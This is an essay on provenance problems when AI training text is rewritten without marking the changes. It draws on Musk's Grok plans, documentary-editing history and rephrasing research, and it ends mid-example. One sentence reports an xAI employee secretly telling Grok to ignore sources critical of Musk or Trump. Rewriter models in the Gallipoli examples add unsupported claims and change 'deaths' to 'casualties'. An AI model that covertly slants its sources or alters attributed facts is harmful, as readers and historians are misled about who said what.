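# Provenance and misattribution when AI training text is rewritten without marking the changes

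## What it means to rewrite training text without marking the changes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, such as a chatbot's replies, after learning from a very large amount of existing text. Most of this learning happens in pretraining, before the developer teaches the model to act as an assistant. The developer gathers web pages, books, articles and computer code into a pretraining corpus and splits the text into tokens, each about the length of a word or part of a word. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum, over all positions in the text, of −log p(next token | the tokens before it), which is small when the model assigns high probabilities to the actual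 next tokens.

European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. In July 2026, Maynard compared the summaries for eleven models in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Developers reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text for six of the models.

Next-token training teaches a model to predict the text it is given, without comparing that text with the world or with an earlier version of the same document. A developer who rewrites a document therefore changes what the model learns to predict, and the model can't detect the change unless it leaves some trace in the corpus.

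### Rewriting and its neighbours

Rewriting, which papers also call rephrasing or recycling, means using a language model to produce a new version of an existing document for training. The usual motive is a shortage of good text. *RePro* (2025), a paper on recycling web pages, describes a developer who starts with a pool of "organic" web text and keeps only the high-quality part, which may hold fewer tokens than the training run needs. The developer therefore has a language model, the rephraser, rewrite organic texts according to an instruction. The developer filters the new versions for quality too, and trains on those that pass together with the high-quality originals. As a result, a page that was too poor to include as written can still enter the corpus in the rephraser's words, with no original beside it.

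Suppose a scanned newspaper from 1911 carries a letter in which a mill owner calls a strike "a wicked folly". A rephraser told to write clear, neutral prose changes the phrase to "a serious mistake" but leaves it in quotation marks and under his name.

| Operation | What the developer does | What happens to the mill owner's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps or removes whole documents | It stays in his words or disappears |
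| Annotation | Adds notes to an intact text | It stays in his words, with a note on its date or author |
| Synthesis without a source | Has a model write a new document | Nothing; the corpus gains, say, a new essay on strikes |
| Rewriting | Has a model write a new version of a document | It stays under his name, in words he did not write |

Only rewriting produces a text that looks like the original document but differs from it. Filtering can bias a corpus, for example by removing every letter from mill owners, but each remaining letter is still good evidence of what its author wrote. A new essay on strikes may contain mistakes, but it has no source text to misreport. A rewritten document can be judged for faithfulness, the degree to which it says what its source text says, without additions or losses.

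In practice, rewriting is hard to separate cleanly from filtering and free composition. Cutting one false sentence from an article resembles filtering, but counts as rewriting here because it changes the article's content. If the instruction is loose enough, rewriting becomes close to free composition. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a systematic comparison of rephrasing methods. The researchers varied the instruction, the rephrasing model and the source dataset, then trained a fresh model on 21 billion tokens of each mixture. Some of their instructions ask for "structured pedagogical rephrasing", which recasts a web page as teaching material. How much of the original wording survives depends heavily on the page.

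The same paper calls its rephrased web pages "synthetic pretraining data". This usage is normal in the field, but it makes developers' disclosures ambiguous, because a company that says it trained on synthetic data could mean newly written arithmetic exercises or altered newspaper articles.

### Four places to record a change

A developer who rewrites the mill owner's letter can record the change in the text that the model reads, in the dataset's metadata, in an archived copy of the original, or in public documentation. "Unmarked" can mean that the record is missing from any of these, and each omission disadvantages different people.

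A mark in the text itself might be a label at the top of the letter, or a note after the quotation giving the original phrase. It is the only kind of record that can reach the model during pretraining, because the model learns from the tokens of the document and from nothing else. Without it, "a serious mistake" arrives with exactly the same standing as any genuine quotation. (Whether models make good use of such marks when they get them is a matter for experiment.)

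Metadata are the fields that a developer stores beside each document: its web address, the date of collection and, if someone recorded them, the name of the rewriting model and the instruction it followed. The model is not trained on these fields, but an auditor with access to the dataset can use them to find every rewritten document, or every document rewritten using a particular faulty instruction. If the rewriting details are missing, the auditor has to guess from style which documents were rewritten.

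Metadata alone cannot restore the lost words, however, so somebody must also keep the source text. Web pages change and vanish, so the developer's copy may be the last one. If it is, deleting it means that even the developer can no longer find out what the mill owner called the strike. The copy also needs an identifier that links it to the rewritten version, because it would otherwise be hard to find in an archive of several trillion tokens.

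Public documentation is for people outside the company, including authors, their heirs and ordinary users of the model, but it tends to lack detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* discloses that the company uses synthetic data and that its datasets contain trillions of tokens. A newspaper archive could not tell from such a statement whether anyone had rewritten its pages.

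A company may keep some of these records without the others. It might have a complete archive and full metadata but train its model on altered quotations that aren't marked in the text, or it might announce the rewriting publicly after discarding the originals. Editors of historical documents call a change silent emendation when neither the text nor its accompanying records reveal it, and they have long had rules about when an editor may make one.

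### Musk's announcement and xAI's documents

Rewriting became a public controversy in June 2025, when Elon Musk proposed it on a far larger scale and for a different purpose. Musk's company xAI develops the Grok models. He wrote on the social network X that a coming version, Grok 3.5 or perhaps Grok 4, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain on the result. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, he had spent the week complaining about Grok's answers. He argued that models trained on "uncorrected data" contain far too much garbage. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true, and some replies contained Holocaust denial. In the posts that Axios quotes, Musk did not mention marking the changes or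 keeping the originals.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of language models, answered that rewriting the data means rewriting history, and compared the plan to Orwell's *1984*. He also suggested why Musk would want to do it. Nearly all developers scrape the same internet, so their models give similar and rather middling answers. Tuning a finished model away from that middle probably makes it less accurate, which leaves changing the data as the remaining option. Marcus doubted that the plan would work because there is too much text to edit by hand, automating the job to Musk's satisfaction would be hard, and the resulting model might do worse on standard tests.

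The volume of text now looks like the smallest of these obstacles, since researchers routinely use models to rephrase web pages. But Musk's plan required a model to decide which statements on a page are false, which is much harder than making the page clearer.

Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former Twitter employee, told Axios that Musk had said aloud what other companies were already discussing. She thought that steering a model through its training data would be fairly expensive, but did not rule it out. Axios lists cheaper ways to slant a model, such as rewarding the preferred answers after pretraining. A company can also change the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that an xAI employee did this in February 2025, telling Grok to ignore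 sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation; xAI confirmed the change, called it unauthorised and reversed it. Because a company can slant a model in these other ways, a political slant in Grok's answers would not be evidence that xAI had rewritten the corpus.

Musk gave more detail on the All-In podcast in September 2025. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents his remarks as a plan for cleaning up training data. Under this plan, Grok identifies what in a Wikipedia page is true, partly true, false or missing, and writes a new page accordingly. Musk said the same method applied to books, PDFs and websites.

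Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, is a public product of this kind. It launched on 27 October 2025 and had 885,279 articles a day later. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that Grokipedia's articles were often almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia, and that the sourcing was poor where they differed. Grokipedia does keep some record of its changes. *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) describes a notice at the end of articles crediting Wikipedia and its licence, and Built In's *Elon Musk Just Released His Own 'Anti-Woke' Wikipedia* adds that users can see the edits Grok has made to each article. However, Grokipedia is a website, and we can't infer from it what text xAI feeds to its models.

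xAI has published little about any rewriting of its training text. When Grok 4 came out, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* listed the model's training datasets and training methods as undisclosed. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, who grade developers on openness, define data processing as any method that substantively changes the content of the data, which plainly includes rewriting. Their *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero on every question about data processing and on both questions about synthetic data.

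The company, by then also using the name SpaceXAI, published more documents in 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the sources of the pretraining data in one sentence. They include "data generated internally", which could cover a rewritten library or a set of coding exercises. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), filed on 8 July under the EU rules, reports synthetic text from the company's own models, including Grok, for "targeted training objectives". An update of 12 August, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names Grok 4.3 as one of the generators and explains that synthetic data fill gaps where specialised material is scarce, with examples for reasoning, coding and safety. The company describes its treatment of collected text as filtering and deduplication, which remove material. It does not mention rewriting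 source documents, and both versions leave blank the optional field for further information on data processing.

That silence is weak evidence either way. The EU form's question about synthetic data doesn't separate rewritten documents from new ones, and as Maynard points out, nobody audits the answers.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether and why they cleaned or processed their datasets, and whether they used synthetic data, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that training datasets are trade secrets whose value lies in not being public. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. An appeals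 court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Meanwhile, xAI has posted a California disclosure that describes its sources in broad groups.

Musk's posts and interviews establish that he intended to rewrite training text, and Grokipedia shows that Grok can rewrite encyclopedia articles in bulk. But his announcement does not show that a corpus was rewritten, and xAI has published nothing that settles whether any Grok model was trained on a rewritten corpus.

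### Four questions about an unmarked change

Unmarked rewriting raises the same questions even when a developer only wants cleaner prose and neither Musk nor anyone's politics is involved.

Factual attribution links a statement to whoever made it. Suppose a rewriting model adds a sentence of "missing context" to an encyclopedia article, between two sentences with footnotes. A reader will credit the addition to the sources in those footnotes, although no source made the claim. Deletions also damage attribution, for instance when the model drops "according to the company" and leaves a bare assertion.

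When training text is rewritten without marking the changes, auditors may not know which text to look for. An author who suspects that a developer trained on her book may run a membership test, which looks for signs that a given text was in a model's training data. She will test her own sentences, but they may not be in the data if the developer trained only on a paraphrase.

A developer that alters a text may have obligations to its author under copyright law. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone adapt an article if they credit the source and share the adaptation on the same terms. Grokipedia can give this credit in a line at the foot of the page. It is much less clear where the credit should go when the adapted article is in a private corpus, or how the law treats a quotation that the named speaker never said.

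A model trained on rewritten text may attribute the rewriter's words to the original author. Suppose a mill owner's letter called the strike of 1911 "a wicked folly" and the rewrite changed this to "a serious mistake". A historian who asks the model about the strike may get the altered phrase in quotation marks, with the right name and date. If other copies of the letter in the corpus keep the original wording, they make the model more likely to quote it correctly, and the answer may depend on how many there are.

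## How documentary editors record changes to a text

Documentary editors publish letters, diaries and official papers so that readers can use them as evidence without visiting the archive. Jared Sparks of Harvard was among the first Americans to do this on a large scale, and his *Writings of George Washington* appeared in the 1830s. The volumes went to Congress, universities and learned societies. O'Leary (2020), in *Washington Writing in the Archival Space of Catharine Maria Sedgwick's The Linwoods*, also mentions abridged versions in Britain and translations into French, German and Italian. Sparks promised "strict justice to the imperishable name of the author". He also corrected Washington's English without marking the changes.

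### The quarrel over Washington's letters

Some of the changes were tiny. In an 1853 pamphlet, *Remarks on a Reprint of the Original Letters of Washington*, Sparks compared part of his text with Washington's letter-books, which held copies of Washington's outgoing mail. In one letter-book, Congress was considering "an answer to give the Commissioners to the address" it had received from them. Sparks had printed this as "an answer to the address, which they have received from the Commissioners". "Logged houses" had become "log houses", which he blamed on the printers. He had also dropped a phrase from another sentence because a copyist's blunder had made nonsense of it.

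None of these changes alters a fact, but the first makes Washington seem a tidier writer than he was. Jameson, in *The History of Historical Writing in America* (1891), calls the general effect of such editing "tame correctness".

The public quarrel was mainly about ten or twelve other letters, which Washington wrote in confidence to his friend Joseph Reed in the first year of the Revolutionary War. Washington had kept no copies. William B. Reed owned the originals. He supplied them to Sparks and later printed them himself in a biography of Joseph Reed. The British historian Lord Mahon noticed that the two printed versions differed, and he and other critics accused Sparks of altering Washington's words and even adding to them.

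One disputed passage is an apology in which Washington explains why he had not shown more courtesy to some gentlemen in Massachusetts. In Sparks's edition he writes "I can only say that I am sorry for it", and in Reed's book "I can not say that I am sorry for it". The critics assumed that Reed's text was right and that Sparks had reversed the meaning.

The critics were wrong. In 1852 Reed went back to the manuscripts and published a *Reprint of the original letters from Washington to Joseph Reed*, in which the word is "only". His earlier book also had "Continental" instead of "Connecticut" in a passage about regiments. It omitted part of a sentence about a "cobweb scheme", so the critics thought Sparks had invented the missing words.

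Sparks was innocent of the most serious charges, but readers could not have confirmed this from his edition. He had revised Washington's prose elsewhere without marking the changes, so readers who found a discrepancy had good reason to suspect him. They could not rely on Reed's book as a check either, because Reed had also corrected grammar and spelling without saying so. The matter could be settled only by consulting the manuscripts, which one man owned.

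Reed's reprint is an early example of a variant record, a record of the different readings of a passage and where each comes from. It italicizes the words that Sparks omitted and marks his changes with an S. Sparks had taken some of the letters from the letter-books, which differ from the letters that Washington sent, and he complained, fairly, that Reed had marked those differences with an S too. In one letter of December 1778, Sparks counted sixteen variations that came from the letter-book. A variant record must name the copy behind each reading so that readers don't attribute a clerk's wording to the editor.

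Sparks also defended the principle of revising. Washington had never meant these letters for the public, and Sparks thought that anyone who published them had a duty to correct them with care. He argued that an omission needed a note if it broke the writer's train of thought or obscured his meaning. This rule leaves the decision to the editor, and readers can't check it because they don't know anything is missing. Jameson concluded that Sparks fell short of the best practice of his own day, but that his critics exaggerated.

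### Evidence and emendation

Documentary editors usually work from a source that survives, and they try to preserve its value as evidence. *A Guide to Documentary Editing*, a handbook that Mary-Jo Kline first published in 1987, distinguishes this work from two other kinds of editing. A classicist editing a Greek play has no manuscript in the author's hand, only later copies, and compares them to work out what the lost original said. The editor of a novel may combine a manuscript with several printings to get closer to what the author intended, and the result may match no existing copy.

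Historians get some of that evidence from details that a copy-editor would remove. *The Conventions of Textual Treatment*, a chapter of the handbook, gives the example of an author whose handwriting is careless in a letter to one person and painstaking in a letter to another, which can show how formal the author was with each of them. Print doesn't preserve handwriting, but it can preserve a misspelling or a missing comma. To judge a general's education or haste from his grammar, a reader has to know that the grammar is his own and not an editor's.

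An emendation is an editor's deliberate change to the wording, spelling or punctuation. It is overt if brackets or a note beside the text reveal it. Editors use "silent" more loosely, and the handbook applies it to any emendation not shown on the page, even one reported in a list at the back of the book. Such a list makes a big difference to readers, because anyone who has it can undo the change.

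### Historians and literary scholars

After the Second World War, American historians and literary scholars developed separate ways of editing texts. Julian Boyd's edition of Thomas Jefferson's papers, which began to appear in 1950, set the pattern for the historians. Boyd collected photocopies of each document's surviving versions, which let him cite their locations and note how they varied. He used symbols for certain details of the manuscript, such as words Jefferson had crossed out. The historians who followed him usually printed what editors call an expanded transcription. They corrected archaic forms and punctuation under general guidelines and kept only selected peculiarities of the original.

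Literary scholars followed the standards of the Center for Editions of American Authors, which the Modern Language Association founded in 1963. The Center gave a seal to volumes that met these standards. For works the author meant to publish, it required a clear text, free of notes and symbols, with an appendix listing the editor's emendations and the differences between editions.

The Center also let editors make some kinds of changes without recording each one, such as correcting slips of the pen or leaving out catchwords (the first word of the next page, repeated at the foot of the page before). Editors had to list every such kind of change in the introductory "note on the text" and report any other change. The Center didn't apply its rules consistently. It gave its seal to some volumes of Mark Twain that had no textual record.

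Marking every detail of a manuscript can make the text harder to read. The editors of Ralph Waldo Emerson's journals used brackets and arrows to show what was in the manuscripts. In a 1968 review titled "Emerson behind Barbed Wire," the critic Lewis Mumford complained of scholarly roadblocks between the reader and Emerson. The editors' defenders answered that the only earlier edition consisted of selections and rewritten snippets, and that scholars from a dozen fields needed the full record.

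### Tanselle's case against partly modernised texts

In January 1978 G. Thomas Tanselle, who had long worked with the Center, became the first to examine the historians' texts closely. His article "Editing of Historical Documents", in *Studies in Bibliography*, surveyed the historical editions published since the war and made two charges, which *A Guide to Documentary Editing* summarises.

Editors' descriptions of their methods were often vague and sometimes contradictory. This matters a great deal in an expanded transcription, where the reader has only a general statement of method and must take the individual changes on trust. If an editor says he has modernised the punctuation "where necessary", a reader looking at a particular comma can't tell whether the author or the editor put it there.

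Tanselle's second charge was that heavy emendation did a disservice to both the documents and their readers, and that historians should have transcribed more literally. This criticism would apply even if every statement of method were perfect. It rests on the view that spelling and punctuation are part of the evidence.

Changes to punctuation can matter to a historian, as changes to words do, because they can alter the meaning. "The delegates who had not been paid went home" means that some of the delegates left. With a comma after "delegates" and another after "paid", it means that they all did. In a 1950 essay, Sir Walter Greg separated "substantives", which affect the author's meaning, from "accidentals" such as spelling and punctuation. This well-known distinction may seem to justify ignoring punctuation, but Greg warned that it was "practical, not philosophic", and he drew it to help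 editors preserve the accidentals. Later printers tended to respect an author's words while changing the spelling and punctuation, so he advised editors to follow an early edition for the accidentals.

A partially modernised text, which keeps some old spellings and corrects others, looks authentic throughout. A reader may mistake an editor's comma for Jefferson's because the word next to it has an eighteenth-century spelling. In a fully modernised or literal text, the reader knows whether the spelling is the author's.

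Tanselle's remedy was literal transcription, but his readers at the time were less sure how much he wanted editors to list. Because of his long association with the Center, they assumed he meant its standard, which required editors to report every emendation outside the declared categories.

The historian John Y. Simon wrote in 1981 that some editors reacted to the article "as if the Japanese had again struck Pearl Harbor". He also thought that the field might one day regard it as the most important advance since Boyd's first volume. Some projects announced that they would print more literal texts. Others changed their methods without telling anyone, hoping their advisers wouldn't notice.

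### The historians' replies

Robert J. Taylor, the editor of the Adams Papers, answered Tanselle at a meeting in 1980. He conceded the first charge and said that an editor's real sin is to announce a policy and then depart from it. But he thought it impractical to record every detail of a manuscript in print.

Nathan Reingold, who edited the papers of the scientist Joseph Henry, pointed out in *Reflections of an Unrepentant Editor* (1983) that nobody can turn handwriting into type without changing something, so even the strictest editor is choosing which changes to accept. He thought that literary editors who tried to record everything ended up with unreadable pages or endless appendixes. He stayed as close to the original as print conveniently allowed, publicly declared every routine change however small, and used footnotes to discuss any detail that might bear on the author's meaning. For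 instance, the Henry edition typically kept raised letters but left out intrusive dashes.

Reingold also denied that one standard could suit everyone. He had lightly modernised a volume of documents for undergraduates, who he thought did not need a pristine text with a mass of footnotes. In his view, the rare scholar who did need one should go to the manuscript.

His defence depends heavily on that last piece of advice. Leaving out Henry's dashes does little harm if a scholar can find the manuscript in an archive. If the manuscript burned, the dashes would be lost, and even with a statement that the editor had removed "intrusive dashes", no one would know where they had been.

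### From the manuscript to the printed page

In practice, editors of both schools need much the same records. They begin by choosing a source text, because a document may survive in several versions. The Library of Congress gives an example from its Washington papers. The letter-book copy of a letter to Jefferson is dated 28 November 1789, but the copy Jefferson received is dated 30 November. The wording can differ too, because Washington sometimes made small final corrections that never reached the letter-book. John C. Fitzpatrick, who edited Washington's writings between 1931 and 1944, used Jefferson's copy and said so in a note. If he had combined the two copies without saying so, he could have printed a version that Washington had neither sent nor filed.

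The next step is a literal transcription, even if the edition will print a heavily corrected text. *Transcribing the Source Text*, another chapter of the handbook, explains that without a literal starting point, editors will struggle to keep a clear record of their own changes. Transcribers therefore turn off automatic correction and type a special code wherever they can't read the source. They type what they see and leave emendation to the senior editors, unless the editor has told them in writing exactly which forms to expand and which misspellings to fix. The editors of Eleanor Roosevelt's papers also have two people transcribe each document independently, a computer compare the results, and a third person proofread the reconciled version against the source.

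Once a transcription has passed proofreading, the editors store an unemended copy and work on another file. Each transcription has its own number linking it to the source. A database records who transcribed it and the dates of transcription, emendation and proofreading, and can also hold the initials of whoever did each job. The handbook warns against automatically applying one substitution to a whole collection. Somebody should check each case, because the same pattern of characters may not always mean the same thing.

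The log identifies the people and the dates, but a reader also needs to know which words changed. Suppose that the mill owner who called the strike of 1911 "a wicked folly" wrote his letter in a hurry, and that his handwritten draft survives. An editor could print a sentence from it in any of these forms:

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Literal | The strike begun to-day is a wicked foly |
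| Marked | The strike begun to-day [today] is a wicked fol[l]y[.] |
| Clean, with a list | The strike begun today is a wicked folly. *Changes: "to-day" to "today"; "foly" to "folly"; full stop added.* |

In the marked version, everything in square brackets is the editor's, so a reader can recover the draft by ignoring the brackets and their contents. The clean version is easier to read, and a reader can still recover the draft from the list of changes with a little more work. The editor might supply missing full stops throughout the edition and declare this in the introduction instead of listing each one. A reader would then know that any full stop might be the editor's, but would need the draft, or a picture of it, to check a particular one.

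A variant record lists differences between copies of a text, separately from the modern editor's emendations. If the newspaper printed "begun on Monday" where the draft has "begun to-day", the editor should report both readings and say which copy has which. Either could be what the mill owner wanted to say.

### Keeping both readings in one file

A printed edition has to choose one of these forms, but a digital one can hold them all. The Text Encoding Initiative, a consortium established in 1987, publishes guidelines for doing this with tags, labels in the file that software can read. For the mill owner's letter, the editor could write:

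```xml
<choice><sic>foly</sic><corr>folly</corr></choice>

<choice><orig>to-day</orig><reg>today</reg></choice>

<app>
  <rdg wit="#draft">to-day</rdg>
  <rdg wit="#newspaper">on Monday</rdg>
</app>
```

The first pair is for mistakes. "Sic" holds the word as it appears in the source, and "corr" holds the editor's correction. The second pair is for forms that were acceptable when the author used them. "Orig" holds the original spelling, and "reg" holds a regularised one. Having separate pairs lets an editor regularise "to-day" in a 1911 text without implying that it was an error. A "choice" tag around each pair marks the two versions as alternatives, so software can display "sic" and "orig" for the literal text or "corr" and "reg" for the clean one.

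"App" is short for apparatus, the editors' name for a body of textual notes. It contains one "rdg", or reading, for each version of the passage, and "wit" names the witness that has it. The editor can record the disagreement without deciding which reading is better. Under the guidelines, the editor can also name the person responsible for a correction and state the editorial policy at the head of the file, including any corrections made silently.

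Such detailed tagging is laborious. Many projects instead publish digital images of the documents beside transcriptions with simpler tags, according to *A Guide to Documentary Editing*. Readers have to compare the two by eye, but they can still find the original wording in the images.

### Declared and recoverable

American editors never fully agreed on whether an edition needs a list of variants at the back. They agreed more easily that readers must be able to judge the editor's work. In effect, editors may leave a change unmarked on the page if they have declared the category it belongs to and readers can still recover the original. Readers then know what to be suspicious of and can check it against the original. Both conditions could apply equally well to a rewritten training corpus.

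Sparks thought he had met the first condition, because he had explained his rules in the introductory parts of Washington's *Writings*. But he believed in making whatever corrections an editor's "judgment and feeling of responsibility should dictate", a category so broad that it gives readers little idea of what to doubt. As for the second condition, the public had no accurate text of the letters to Joseph Reed until their owner reprinted them in 1852, about eighteen years after he had sent them to Sparks.

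The current edition of Washington's papers follows the spelling and punctuation of the documents more closely than earlier editions did, as one of its editors told the history blog Boston 1775 (2008). The Library of Congress has also put images of its Washington collection online, so readers can check the published text of those documents against the manuscripts.

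## How language models rewrite training text and what they change

A documentary editor decides on each change separately and keeps a literal transcription for reference. A developer who rewrites training text writes one instruction, called a prompt, and a program sends it to a language model with each of perhaps a billion pages. Nobody reads most of the results. How a particular sentence changes depends on the prompt, the model's tendencies and any automatic checks the developer has added.

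Developers rewrite training text mainly to get more usable text from the web, repair bad scans of printed pages, and make harmful material safe to learn from. The prompts for these jobs differ a lot, and so do the mistakes that models make in them.

### Rewriting web pages for quality

In 2024, Pratyush Maini and several co-authors proposed WRAP, or Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, an early and influential method. Its Wikipedia-style prompt, reprinted in *RePro*, is a single sentence requesting "a diverse paraphrase" of a paragraph in high-quality English, with no rule about names, figures or quotations. They used Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to write the paraphrases, then mixed them with ordinary web text.

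In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different blends of text, using WRAP-style prompts and the same Mistral model for the rephrasing. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given level of prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep some original pages in the corpus, though not necessarily the ones they rewrote.

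Companies soon began rewriting training text on a large scale. NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. The same paper lists Microsoft's Phi-4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Arcee's Trinity Large among recent models whose pretraining data included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Some of those tokens may be newly composed rather than rewritten, so the amount of rewritten text may be smaller.

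The prompts vary widely in how strictly they require the model to preserve the source. One of the Nemotron-CC prompts tells the model not to add or alter details, and another tells it to keep technical terms and important values. BeyondWeb, a commercial project, uses a prompt for a standalone summary that does not refer to the text. A model following that instruction can easily drop a phrase such as "the company claims".

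ReWire, which Thao Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, goes furthest in rewriting its sources. Its prompt presents every web page as "a draft from an AI Assistant", so the model has nothing to indicate that the page is a document with an author. The prompt requests an improved response at least as long as the draft, but it also has the model remove noise and digressions, so the model must replace whatever it cuts with new material.

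#### FinePhrase

FinePhrase is an open dataset that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released with the 2026 comparison of rephrasing methods. The researchers used a small model called SmolLM2 to turn pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, into maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials. The dataset contains 1.35 billion documents and 486 billion tokens. Because SmolLM2 has only 1.7 billion parameters, the rewriting took only about 14,700 hours of graphics processor time. ReWire took roughly 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens because its rewriter has 70 billion parameters.

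The researchers judged each method by the trained model's average score on twelve standard tests. Models trained with FinePhrase's tables averaged 17.18, compared with 13.77 for DCLM, the best collection of unrewritten web pages in the comparison. This is a sensible way to find out what improves test scores, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. When the researchers examined 1,000 maths problems from each of two rewriters, all of Qwen3's had a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. SmolLM2's output still produced the better model, probably because it was more varied.

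Some of these conversions are barely meant to preserve the document. The maths prompt has the model build a word problem from the numbers on the page. If the mill owner's letter of 1911 gave the number of strikers and their weekly wage, the model could write a multiplication exercise about the payroll, which would keep his figures but leave out his opinion of the strike.

#### Training a rewriter to be faithful

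Prompts alone give a developer limited control, so some researchers train the rewriter itself. *RePro* describes how to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score for each rewrite is

reward = 3 × (quality of the rewrite − quality of the original) + S + T + L

A second model rates the quality of each rewrite, up to 5. Three other scores check faithfulness. S is 1 if the rewrite is similar enough in meaning to the original, T is 1 if it keeps the layout, and L is 1 if it is at most 1.25 times as long. Each is otherwise 0. One extra point of quality adds as much to the reward as passing all three checks. The rewriter learned both to improve quality and to pass the checks, and the share of pages with the top quality rating rose from 20% to 60%.

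The researchers used rewriters with one and four billion parameters on a pool of 72 billion tokens. Models trained on equal parts good originals and good rewrites scored 3.7% to 14.5% higher than models trained on originals alone. The smaller rewriter needed 727 hours of processor time, including its own training, while ReWire would need 63,360 hours for the same job.

The same two researchers later built SynPro, which repeatedly rewrites a model's training pages as the model learns from them. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) consider a developer who has only a tenth of the text that a model's size calls for. Developers usually train on that text repeatedly. SynPro adds paraphrases and versions in other forms, such as questions and answers. Whenever the model stops improving, SynPro trains the rewriter further, rewarding it for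 text that the model has not yet learned.

Training the smallest model repeatedly on 0.8 billion tokens of original text helped it as much as 6.6 billion tokens of fresh text would have. Adding SynPro's rewrites raised this equivalent to 34.1 billion tokens, but it fell to 13.8 billion when Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness. In this case, a developer who only wants a better model and a historian who wants an accurate one both benefit from faithful rewrites, though their interests align only as far as the faithfulness checks can detect errors.

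#### One page about Gallipoli

*RePro* prints eight rewrites of a short web page listing five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. The page gives the number of deaths for each Allied nation, beginning with 43,000 British, and mentions that the Allies withdrew. It has no account of how the fighting began or went. Four of the rewrites show how differently the methods treat it:

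| Rewriter | The 43,000 British deaths | Something that is not on the page |
|---|---|---|
| WRAP's prompt | Still deaths | The campaign has become "a symbol of bravery" |
| *RePro*, fully trained | "Casualties" | The Allies made "initial advances" |
| Trained for quality only | Still deaths, now "estimates" | The operation began on 19 May 1915 |
| Trained to please a simpler quality filter | No figure at all | Heavy losses "on both sides" |

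The change from "deaths" to "casualties" is easy to miss. In military usage casualties normally include the wounded, so a reader of the new version would conclude that far fewer than 43,000 British soldiers died. ReWire's version adds the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and dates the start of the campaign to 19 February 1915. The version trained for quality only puts it three months later. Since the source has no date, a later reader can't use it to decide between them. (February is right: it is when the naval bombardment began.)

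The researchers conclude that their own rewriter "strictly adheres" to the original. It stays much closer than most of the others, but it added the claim "initial advances", which is not in the source, even though the prompt forbids such additions.

Another of the paper's examples shows that a rewrite can make a statement seem more authoritative without changing its content. On a page about job interviews, a candidate answers a programming question with "i THINK", works through the binary digits and gets the right result. The rewrite removes "i THINK" and sets out the reasoning in the style of a textbook, so the candidate's guess now looks like an expert's explanation. An automatic quality filter placed the original page in the bottom 5% of the pool and the rewrite in the top 3%. This is what the filter's designers wanted, because the rewrite explains the answer better.

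There is slight evidence that such changes affect the trained model. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter model rewrite Portuguese web pages in four styles, from simplified to technical. Rewriting good pages raised the trained model's average score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor pages raised it by 0.5. On general knowledge, however, the model trained on the good pages without rewrites scored higher, at 48.2 points against 44.8.

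Almeida and colleagues suggest that rewriting may sometimes distort facts, but their experiment can't confirm this. They trained each model once, so the gap between the models could be due to chance. The model trained without rewrites also saw every original page four times, which may have helped it memorise facts.

### Cleaning scanned text

Old books and newspapers reach a corpus as photographs of pages, which optical character recognition (OCR) converts into text, often badly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model trained entirely on English text from before 1931. Its corpus of 260 billion tokens includes books, newspapers, patents and court decisions, and OCR had to convert most of it from scans.

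They found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Cleaning the OCR text with simple pattern-matching rules, which find and fix regular kinds of garbling, raised this to about 70%.

Rules of this kind are fairly safe because they can only make the substitutions that somebody wrote into them. They leave a lot of damage behind, though. Levine and colleagues print a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which the Scarecrow compares the Emerald City with the land of the Munchkins:

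`everytliinff is ere, while inthe country of the Mui ^l^avorite color`

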